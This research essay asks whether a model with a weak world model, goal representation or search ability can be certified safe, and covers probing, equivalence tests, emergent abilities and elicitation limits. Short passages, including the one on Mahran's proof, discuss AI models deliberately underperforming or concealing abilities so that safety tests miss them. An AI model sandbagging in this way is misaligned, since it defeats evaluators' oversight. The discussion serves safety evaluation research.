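# Thresholds for when a model's world model, goal representation or search is too weak to matter

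## The argument that a model lacking one part of agency is safe

In AI research, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about some outcome, such as a chess program or a delivery robot. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that would pursue a harmful outcome competently, over many steps and around obstacles. One reply is that a particular model can't do this because it lacks a model of the world, a goal, or the ability to search through possible actions, all of which agency needs. But trained models rarely lack any of these outright, and instead have weak versions of them. The reply therefore needs a measurable threshold below which a part is too weak to matter, and it isn't obvious that anyone can set one.

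The systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetic function, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed from one use to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each input, layer by layer. To produce a passage, software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is fed back in as input and so serves as working memory.

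A model by itself only outputs text. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it memory, tools, repeated calls or a task loop, which lets the same model edit files or book a flight.

Most tests of such a system examine its outputs. Inspecting its internals means examining its weights and activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. They train it on activations recorded in many situations where they already know the right answer, then test it on situations it hasn't seen. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it, so researchers also overwrite activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

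### An agent on a grid

For example, an agent could be placed on a square grid where some cells are walls and one is the goal. Each turn it moves up, down, left or right, and if it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

A world model is information that lets a system predict how its environment changes under its actions. On a grid, this is the rule that "up" leads to the cell above unless that cell is a wall. A map of everything's current position is only a state representation. An agent could have a perfect map and still not know which cell "up" leads to, so it would have to try moves and see what happens. This takes only a few turns on a grid, but it can do more harm where mistakes are irreversible.

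A goal representation is an internal state that specifies an outcome and causally steers behaviour towards it. An agent that lacks only this part can foresee where every route ends but has no reason to prefer one. It will wander or repeat a habit from training, such as moving down and to the right because the goal was usually there.

Search means generating and comparing possible actions, or sequences of actions, before choosing one. An agent with a map, the movement rule and a goal but no search might always take the step that brings it nearest to the goal. This policy is optimal on an open grid. But if a U-shaped wall stands in the way with its open side facing the agent, the agent walks into the pocket and stays there, because every way out begins with a step away from the goal.

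In some grids, an agent can reach the goal even with a part missing. If the walls form a maze without loops, an agent that keeps its left hand on the wall will eventually reach the goal without a map, predictions or any comparison of routes, though it will usually take far longer than it needs to. Whether a part is necessary therefore depends on the environment and on how well the agent must perform to count as successful.

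### The premises

The safety argument runs as follows.

1. The harm in question requires effective pursuit of an outcome over many steps.
2. Such pursuit requires a world model, a goal representation and search, each above some strength.
3. In this model, one of the three is below that strength.
4. So this model cannot cause the harm.

Anyone who accepts (1) to (3) has to accept (4). Premise (1) limits what the conclusion covers, because some harms need no such pursuit, as when a person asks a model for a single dangerous recipe.

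The argument is attractive because it requires little work from the evaluator. To show that a capable agent is safe, an evaluator has to understand its goals and how it would act in untested circumstances, and neither is possible for a large network today. Showing that a model lacks a necessary part of agency takes only one measurement, and the evaluator can choose whichever part is easiest to measure. Similarly, a mechanic who finds the tank empty can tell without opening the engine that the car won't drive off, though someone could refill the tank later. A measurement of the model's internals also seems harder to fake than good behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with bad goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that was useful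 to it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the most similar published argument. It describes agency as having three pillars, each a matter of degree: goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). It claims that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper describes, and so proposes seeking safety by limiting one of them, mainly affordances or goal-directedness.

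That is a proposal for building systems, and a builder is in a better position than an evaluator. According to the paper, a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on what people ask for and prefer) typically make it goal-directed. A builder who leaves out those stages can cite the training procedure as a reason to expect a weak goal. Someone evaluating a finished model has only measurements to support premise (3).

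### Why "absent" has to become "too weak"

Premise (3) is hard to state because trained networks don't simply have or lack a part. Arghal and colleagues tested almost exactly the grid example, using GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, as the agent. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and chose one move at a time on grids from 7×7 to 15×15. All of its moves were optimal on grids without walls, compared with 66.6% on the most maze-like grids.

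They then trained a probe to predict what stood in each cell from the activations just before the model began its reasoning. Its best accuracy was 75.7% of cells, on 11×11 grids. The probe spread the labels for "agent" and "goal" over several neighbouring cells and often missed walls, but its best guess at the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off on the largest grids. This is a blurred map, and strictly a state representation. The map alone doesn't show whether the model also predicts what its moves will do.

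To look for plans, the team trained a second decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. After the model had reasoned, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, and it did best at this with activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but beating that is weak evidence of a plan, because real paths across a grid tend to continue in the same direction and a decoder can use this pattern without finding any plan. The activations therefore contain some trace of a plan beyond the next step, but not much.

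The model's goal was imperfect too, since something other than the stated goal influenced part of its behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

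Every part is present here to some degree, but each is imperfect. The strength of a part can't be inferred from how well the agent performs. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the blurred map that the probe recovered, so much of what looks like weak goal-direction may be the result of a poor map. Philosophers and psychologists would not find this odd; *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, treats agency as coming in different kinds and levels. These results mean that premise (3) has to name a quantity, a number for it, and the conditions under which it was measured.

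### Where the three parts come from

The division of an agent into world model, goal and search comes from several attempts to say what kind of mechanism would make a trained network dangerous. These attempts differ in ways that matter to premise (2).

The search and represented-goal parts of agency draw heavily on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They were concerned that training, itself a search for good weights, might produce a network that runs its own search in pursuit of ends its makers didn't choose. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle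 very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search was carried out by its designer and not by the cap.

A world model isn't part of that definition, although a planner that predicts the outcomes of its plans would need one. The paper also doesn't assert premise (2). According to a footnote, the main concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but the footnote adds that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The supporting argument is in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the same work. It notes that finely tuned rules of thumb had not scaled to Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs of the time used hand-written tree search. It suggests that a network that played chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have had to learn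 something similar internally. This is decent evidence that search helps a great deal in such games, but weaker evidence that nothing else would work, and it describes game-playing programs as of 2019.

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), a forum essay subtitled "capabilities without desires", gives a different list of four features: goals, situational awareness (an understanding of the world that bears on the goals), planning capacity, and implementation capacity (the ability to act). The essay tentatively holds that an effective agent must have all four in some form, which is close to premise (2). But they need not all be in one place. A company that hires consultants gets its plans from outside, and a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the patient's wishes. If that is right, other parts of a system could supply a feature that the language model lacks,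 so measuring the model alone can't show that the whole system lacks it. A commenter on the essay doubted that the features can be separated so neatly, since what an agent bothers to find out depends on its goals, and expected parts taken from different sources to work less well than parts that had developed together. A co-author wrote about a year later that the essay raises many more questions than it answers.

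| Source | World model | Goal | Search | Further part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger and colleagues | not in the definition | represented objective | internal search | none |
| owencb | situational awareness | goals | planning capacity | implementation capacity |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | within intelligence | goal-directedness | within intelligence | affordances |

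Other researchers have asked whether a system must have this structure to behave competently. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short reference page, Scott Garrabrant raised the idea in 2019 and John Wentworth popularised it. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022), Wentworth conjectures that a system which steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

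In the discussion under that post, Alex Flint described a system in which a probe would find no overall world model. The system starts with some plan, then repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan to do better in each of them, giving more weight to the ones that fit better. Over many rounds, the plan should converge to the one an agent would reach by first settling what the world is like and then planning. Yet the system never stores its overall picture of the world. Flint concedes that it would generally need more computation, and that it would be very interesting if the most efficient version kept modelling and planning apart. Nobody in the discussion showed that it does. This is a problem for premise (3), because a failed search for a world model may mean only that the model is not in one place.

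Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to turn the question into mathematics. The working hypothesis has the same three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. Altair considers policies, meaning any rules that map what a system has observed to what it does next, and imagines a score for agent structure that runs from 0 for a bare look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hope is for a function ε such that every policy π satisfies

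$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t, d, \ell)$$

where t is how long the policy has run, d is how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and ℓ is the greatest length its description may have. As the run lengthens and the shortfall shrinks, ε should go to zero. The length limit is there to exclude look-up tables. A table that lists the right response to every possible history performs perfectly with no structure worth the name, but it needs a row for each history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time.

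The contrapositive of such a result would put numbers into premise (2) by stating that a policy of limited length whose structure score is below 1 − ε must fall short of the ideal by more than d. This is nearly what the safety argument needs, except that the score covers the whole policy and the argument needs a score for each part. Altair says there is no theorem yet, or even a conjecture, because the structure score and the performance measure are still undefined, and allows that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure.

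### Agency as a pattern in behaviour

All of this assumes that agency is something inside the system, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed. He held that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it and asking what it would then do, which he called the intentional stance. To call something an agent is, roughly, to say that the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, and it can do so whatever the thing's internal mechanism. Evan Hubinger, in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, mentioned Dennett's approach among the existing definitions and gave his own "very mechanistic" one alongside it.

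In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a problem for lists of necessary conditions. They start from an account in the philosophy of biology on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. A system that lacks any one of these is not an agent, which is the same logic as premise (2). They then argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on choices the observer makes. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so, and ruling that goal out as trivial requires a principle from outside the thermostat.

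*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes a case similar to the grid. A slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system, finds the shortest path through a maze to food, and when experimenters cut that path, it finds the next best. Developmental biologists count this as goal-directed behaviour. According to Hallgren, most cognitive scientists would deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no working memory and no mental representation of a goal. They may be right, but the mould still reaches the food. It grows down all the corridors at once and withdraws from the bad ones, so it compares routes by trying them rather than by working them out beforehand.

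None of this refutes premise (2). Dennett's view is about when we can call something an agent, and the safety argument doesn't need that word. It needs only the claim that pursuing an outcome over a long range requires certain machinery. But the argument can no longer make that claim true by definition. It has to defend it as an empirical claim about networks of practical size, in environments where a simple rule like following the wall isn't good enough. So far the support for it consists of evidence from board games, some reasonable intuitions and an unproved conjecture.

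The dependence on where the observer draws the boundary is a more serious problem for the argument. Abel and colleagues note that one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around its last few layers, and the agent's properties change accordingly. With a language model, the choice is whether to include the scaffold within the boundary. An evaluator who probes the bare network to establish premise (3), and then concludes in (4) that the deployed system with its memory, tools and task loop is safe, has drawn a conclusion about a different system from the one tested.

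## What a bound on weakness must specify

To test the claim that one part of a model is too weak for dangerous agency, an evaluator has to turn it into a component bound. This is a stated upper limit on the part's measured strength, together with the claim that below the limit the part doesn't matter. In symbols, the evaluator claims that

$$\max_{e \in E} s(M, T, e) \le b \le D - m$$

where s is the quantity measured, M the system and T the class of tasks. E is the range of elicitation, meaning the prompts, fine-tuning and tools that might bring out the most the model can do. The bound is b, and D is the danger threshold, the strength at which the system could cause a specified serious harm. The margin m allows for errors in D and for later improvements in the model. The left-hand inequality also needs a confidence level, because it rests on a finite number of tests.

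The claim "this model cannot plan" leaves all of this open. Here is one way to fill it in, using mazes.

| Item | One way to fill it in | Risk if it stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | share of mazes for which the model writes a complete correct route at the first attempt | "plan" could also mean a sensible next step |
| Tasks | random mazes with a route of exactly 20 moves, and dead ends that make wall-following too slow | a model that fails at mazes may plan well in code |
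| System | the weights plus written reasoning, without tools | the deployed system may have tools |
| Elicitation | fine-tuning on 10,000 solved mazes, then the best of five prompts | the failure may be due to a bad prompt |
| Confidence | 95% | a handful of failures could count as proof |
| Margin | bound at 1%, danger threshold at 10% | a small improvement could make the model dangerous |

The numbers are invented. The system row matters because a model that can run code could write a standard path-finding program and solve every maze, even if it never finds a route by itself. The danger threshold is the hardest item to fill in, because someone has to work out how much planning of this kind a given harm requires and express it in the same unit as the test.

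### Detection, effect and danger

A test's detection limit is the smallest strength it can distinguish from zero. It is easy to confuse this limit with the strength at which a component starts to affect performance, or to confuse either with the danger threshold.

If an agent on a grid looks two steps ahead, a good test could detect this search. But looking two steps ahead won't get the agent out of a U-shaped pocket five cells deep, and on an open grid it wouldn't need to look ahead at all. The search is therefore detectable but doesn't affect performance in either place, though it would in a shallower pocket. Whether the search is dangerous is a separate question that depends on what harm the agent could do with two steps of foresight.

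The danger threshold may not be the highest of the three. If a harm needs only one success in 10,000 attempts, a test with 300 attempts will probably miss an ability strong enough to cause it. A test can support a bound only if its detection limit is well below the danger threshold.

Medical laboratories make similar distinctions when they measure a substance in a sample. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* separates the limit of blank (the highest reading that samples without the substance tend to give), the limit of detection, and the limit of quantification, above which the measured amount is reliable. According to *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, laboratories can set the limit of blank at the mean of repeated blank readings plus 1.65 standard deviations, then find the detection limit with samples that contain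 a little of the substance. The paper adds that a low detection limit isn't enough for clinical use. An evaluator of AI models could copy the procedure by running the test on an untrained network, then on one trained to plan exactly three steps ahead. This would give the detection limit, but it would not show how many steps are dangerous.

A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. The longest task in the narrow cyber suite of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a human 12 hours, and in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The upper error bars on their results are therefore very wide, so the suite can't support an upper bound for either model.

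### Reversing the burden of proof

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 mazes and it solves none. A standard significance test assumes that the model has no ability and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Here they don't, but this doesn't show that the model can't plan, because a model that solves one maze in ten would also fail all 20 about 12% of the time.

Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often mistakenly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* suggests that warnings haven't stopped them because they often do need to show that an effect is negligible. Safety evaluators have the same need, and the standard test also gives them a bad incentive, because the fewer mazes they try, the less likely the test is to reject the hypothesis of no ability.

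Equivalence testing starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the effect is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, and the researcher has to collect enough data to reject it. Lakens describes a procedure with two one-sided tests, since an effect can be too large in either direction. A safety evaluator needs only the test against the upper bound, just as a non-inferiority trial in medicine only has to show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set amount. With a small or careless test, the evaluator now fails to reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

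The smallest effect that matters has to come from outside the test. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, where researchers use 9 mm because patients say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, at that difference. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation experiment, instead used the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the original study was large enough, but it would be a mistake for a safety bound, because the threshold would depend on what a study could detect rather than on what is dangerous.

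The calculation for the mazes is simple. If the model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials,

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1% per trial. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 20 mazes, the exact bound is 14%, which is above the supposed danger threshold of 10%. So the same observation, no successes, supports the safety claim after 300 trials and not after 20.

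If the model solves one maze out of 300, the claim that it cannot plan is false, since guessing 20 moves in a row is practically impossible. But the upper bound on its success rate only rises to about 1.6%, still far below 10%, so the bound remains useful. No number of failures can show that the success rate is exactly zero.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of side effects that didn't occur in a trial. The rule can assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has, so 3/n should be read as the highest rate compatible with the data at that confidence, not as an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to check how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long.

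The maze trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 mazes, and the model tends to fail a given maze every time or never, the evaluator effectively has closer to 30 trials and a bound near 10%. The bound also applies only to mazes drawn in the same way and only to single attempts, so a user who can try hundreds of times and recognise a success can have a much higher chance of getting one. At 99% confidence, 300 failures without a success give a bound of 1.5%, and a bound of 1% takes about 460.

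### How the metric can create or hide a jump

A model could complete fewer than 1% of maze routes correctly, and so satisfy the bound, while getting nearly four in five moves right. If each move is right with probability q, independently of the others, a 20-move route is right with probability q^20. This is just under 1% at q = 79%, 12% at 90%, and 36% at 95%. A fairly modest improvement in accuracy per move would therefore take such a model past the danger threshold.

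In 2023 this arithmetic became central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which earlier researchers had defined as abilities that small language models lack, large ones have, and nobody could predict from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps in performance came mostly from the choice of metric. If the error per token falls smoothly as models grow, a score that requires L correct tokens in a row will stay near zero and then rise sharply. A cut-off has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden score rises as a log s + b with model size s, but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds τ, so the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single size.

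Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models when only exactly right answers counted, but performance improved smoothly with size when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the exact-answer metric, so their earlier scores of zero were partly due to too few questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

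Later replies show that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the formula's cut-off, although most people would call that a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where the jump remains under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models at different stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance began to improve only once the pre-training loss (the average error in predicting text) fell below a certain point, whether performance was measured by accuracy or by the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Random Scaling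 of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting weights. Even on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token, the models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out around an average.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give the most direct evidence about mechanism. They used the Pythia models, small language models with copies saved throughout training, with ten random starts for each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The time of the jump varied with the random start, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. The researchers then took the attention patterns (which earlier tokens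 the network draws on) of 16 components from the copy after the jump and imposed them on the copy before it, which recovered most of the difference between the two. So even a smooth metric, the probability of the correct token, gave little indication that the earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed for the task.

The models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks had one-token answers, so the setting was very different from planning in a current model. The results also concern jumps during training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so both findings can be right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a real change of mechanism.

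An evaluator who sets a component bound should report a smooth measure, such as the share of correct moves, alongside the all-or-nothing one, and check the margin on both. If the bound allows 79% correct moves and danger starts at 89%, the rate at which a model gets 10% of complete routes right, then a tenfold margin in complete routes is only ten percentage points in correct moves. A smooth measure can still hide sudden jumps, because an average over many abilities rises smoothly even when each one appears suddenly, if they appear at different times. Some jumps are real, so the evaluator should test each new version of a model before applying an earlier version's bound to it.

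### Elicited scores are lower bounds

No test can fully establish the maximum over E. An evaluator tries some prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and the best result shows only that the model can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, since there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was optimal. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a kind of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

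Newer models seem to gain more from extra computation than older ones such as GPT-4 Turbo. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in 2026, estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A bound based on the 2.5 million token budget would have been too low by a factor of about seven, and more trials at that budget wouldn't have corrected it.

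A bound on weakness must specify the scaffold as well as the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds that produced large gains for weaker models on tasks about other people's beliefs and goals. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation used is really a claim about a test configuration.

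More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget brought one model almost no improvement on cybersecurity tasks, even though the model had hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. This suggests that evaluators could get from lower bounds to an upper bound by increasing elicitation until the score stops rising.

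McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define such a plateau. They take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and scale it to a tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here y is the score in percentage points and cap is the largest budget tested. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score flattened out within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget from there to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, and most of the newer models were still improving at the largest budget.

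A plateau supports an upper bound only for the kinds of elicitation that the evaluator varied. The HealthBench result looks like good evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the share above a median cut-off was 14.2 points higher for the best of the models' repeated submissions than for their first answers. They interpret this as showing that revising an answer can help even when a longer run doesn't. So scores can stay flat as the number of tokens grows and still rise with another kind of elicitation.

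A lower bound can still support an upper-bound claim when there is good reason to think nobody relevant will elicit more than the evaluator did. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people. A developer can fine-tune the model and remove its safety training, and most attackers can't do either while the weights stay secret. The developer loses this advantage if the weights are released or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it may be better at using its abilities than the evaluators are at eliciting them.

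*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what an argument from inability needs. A team looks for strategies that could cause harm and designs tasks a model would have to complete to carry them out. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, the fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability if the model has it, and the inability must last for as long as the model is in use. An evaluator could partly test the fine-tuning's reliability by training a model to conceal a known ability and checking whether fine-tuning recovers it, but success with one concealed ability doesn't guarantee success with another.

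A model that deliberately conceals its ability is a harder case. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a proof that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can pass for a weaker model, and that no behavioural test would expose it. Stronger elicitation doesn't help, because the model can keep giving the weaker model's answers. The proof assumes that the model can compute whatever imitation it needs, so it shows that tests can't rule out such concealment, without showing that concealment is likely. Internal measurements are harder to fake, but Mahran uses similar reasoning to argue that a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states can't show that the network treats them as the same.

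### A trigger needs less than a certificate

These problems matter much less if the bound is only a trigger, meaning that a score above it leads to more scrutiny. Success in a test is solid evidence of ability, which is enough to justify that scrutiny. A false alarm leads to some weeks of further testing. A miss is worse, but later tests may still catch the problem. It therefore makes sense to set a trigger low, for instance at the first maze the model solves.

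A certificate is a claim that a model below the bound is safe to release. Let C be the loss from holding back a harmless model and H the loss from the harm a dangerous model would do. If holding back a dangerous model prevents that harm, release is the better choice only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below about C/H. If H is 10,000 times C, the evaluator has to be 99.99% sure that the model is harmless.

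More trials alone won't make the evaluator sure enough that the model is too weak to matter. In the example, a model at the danger threshold of 10% would fail all 300 mazes with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so bad luck in sampling is not a serious worry. But if there is a 1% chance that the model has the ability and the elicitation missed it, the evaluator can be at most about 99% sure, however many mazes the model fails. The same limit applies if there is a 1% chance that mazes are the wrong tasks or that the danger threshold is in the wrong place.

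A trigger for further testing can become a certificate of weakness without anyone deciding that it should. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which in-depth evaluation follows if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The policy introduces prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use at the in-depth stage. So a model that does badly in the preliminary tests because of weak elicitation may never reach the tests that would correct the mistake. A developer could find out how often this happens by running the in-depth evaluation on some models whose preliminary results did not call for it.

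## World model: what probe accuracy measures

An evaluator who claims that a model's world model is too weak to matter needs a numerical measure of its strength. The usual one is probe accuracy, the share of facts about the current situation that a probe reads correctly from the model's activations. Probe accuracy is easy to compute but hard to turn into a component bound, because low and high scores each have several possible causes.

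### Training and scoring a probe

To test whether an agent on a grid represents the walls, an evaluator runs the model on thousands of grids and records its activations at one layer and one token, which gives a list of numbers x for each grid. The evaluator then trains a probe to label each cell "wall" or "open" from x, keeping the model's weights fixed. The probe's accuracy is the share of cells it labels correctly on grids not used to train it.

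The simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where W is a table of adjustable weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A non-linear probe adds a step:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe pick up combinations such as "A or B but not both", which a linear probe can't.

The labels describe only the present, so a high score is evidence of a state representation but not of a world model. To test for a world model, the evaluator could train a probe to predict where the agent would end up after a move it didn't take. But a non-linear probe might compute this from the agent's position and the walls, so the evaluator would have to train a second probe on those alone and check whether the probe on the full activations is more accurate. *An Introduction to World Models for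 Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It cites game-playing networks as evidence that world representations can emerge from predicting text, and adds that further training on records of actions and their results can improve a language model's predictions of consequences.

### Boards inside Othello networks

The best-known probing results come from Othello, a game on an 8×8 board in which a player places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when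 the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% or more that linear probes got wrong on a network with random weights. The best non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on the random network. So the non-linear probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

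Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels caused the linear probe's low accuracy. When they replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, the accuracy of a linear probe at the same layer rose from 74.8% to 99.6%. An evaluator who had set a bound of 80% on the original linear probe would have certified the network's world model as weak, even though the network represented the board almost perfectly.

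Both teams also checked whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They edited several layers in a row because later layers can otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even on boards that can't arise in legal play. Nanda and colleagues got the average down to 0.10 with a simpler edit, which added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

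Even here, the board is only part of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. They also found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this representation changed its predictions. Representing flipped discs is closer to a world model than representing the board alone, because it concerns how a move changes the board.

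Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and found that they learned highly similar board features. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one network.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can be compared against a random network or against a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

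A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. It could have got most of its score by memorising, which its accuracy on the real task alone doesn't show. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

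*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One reason is that each word's random label depends only on the word's identity, which activations usually contain, so the network can help with the control task too. Low selectivity leaves open whether the accuracy came from the probe or the network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes, so it doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

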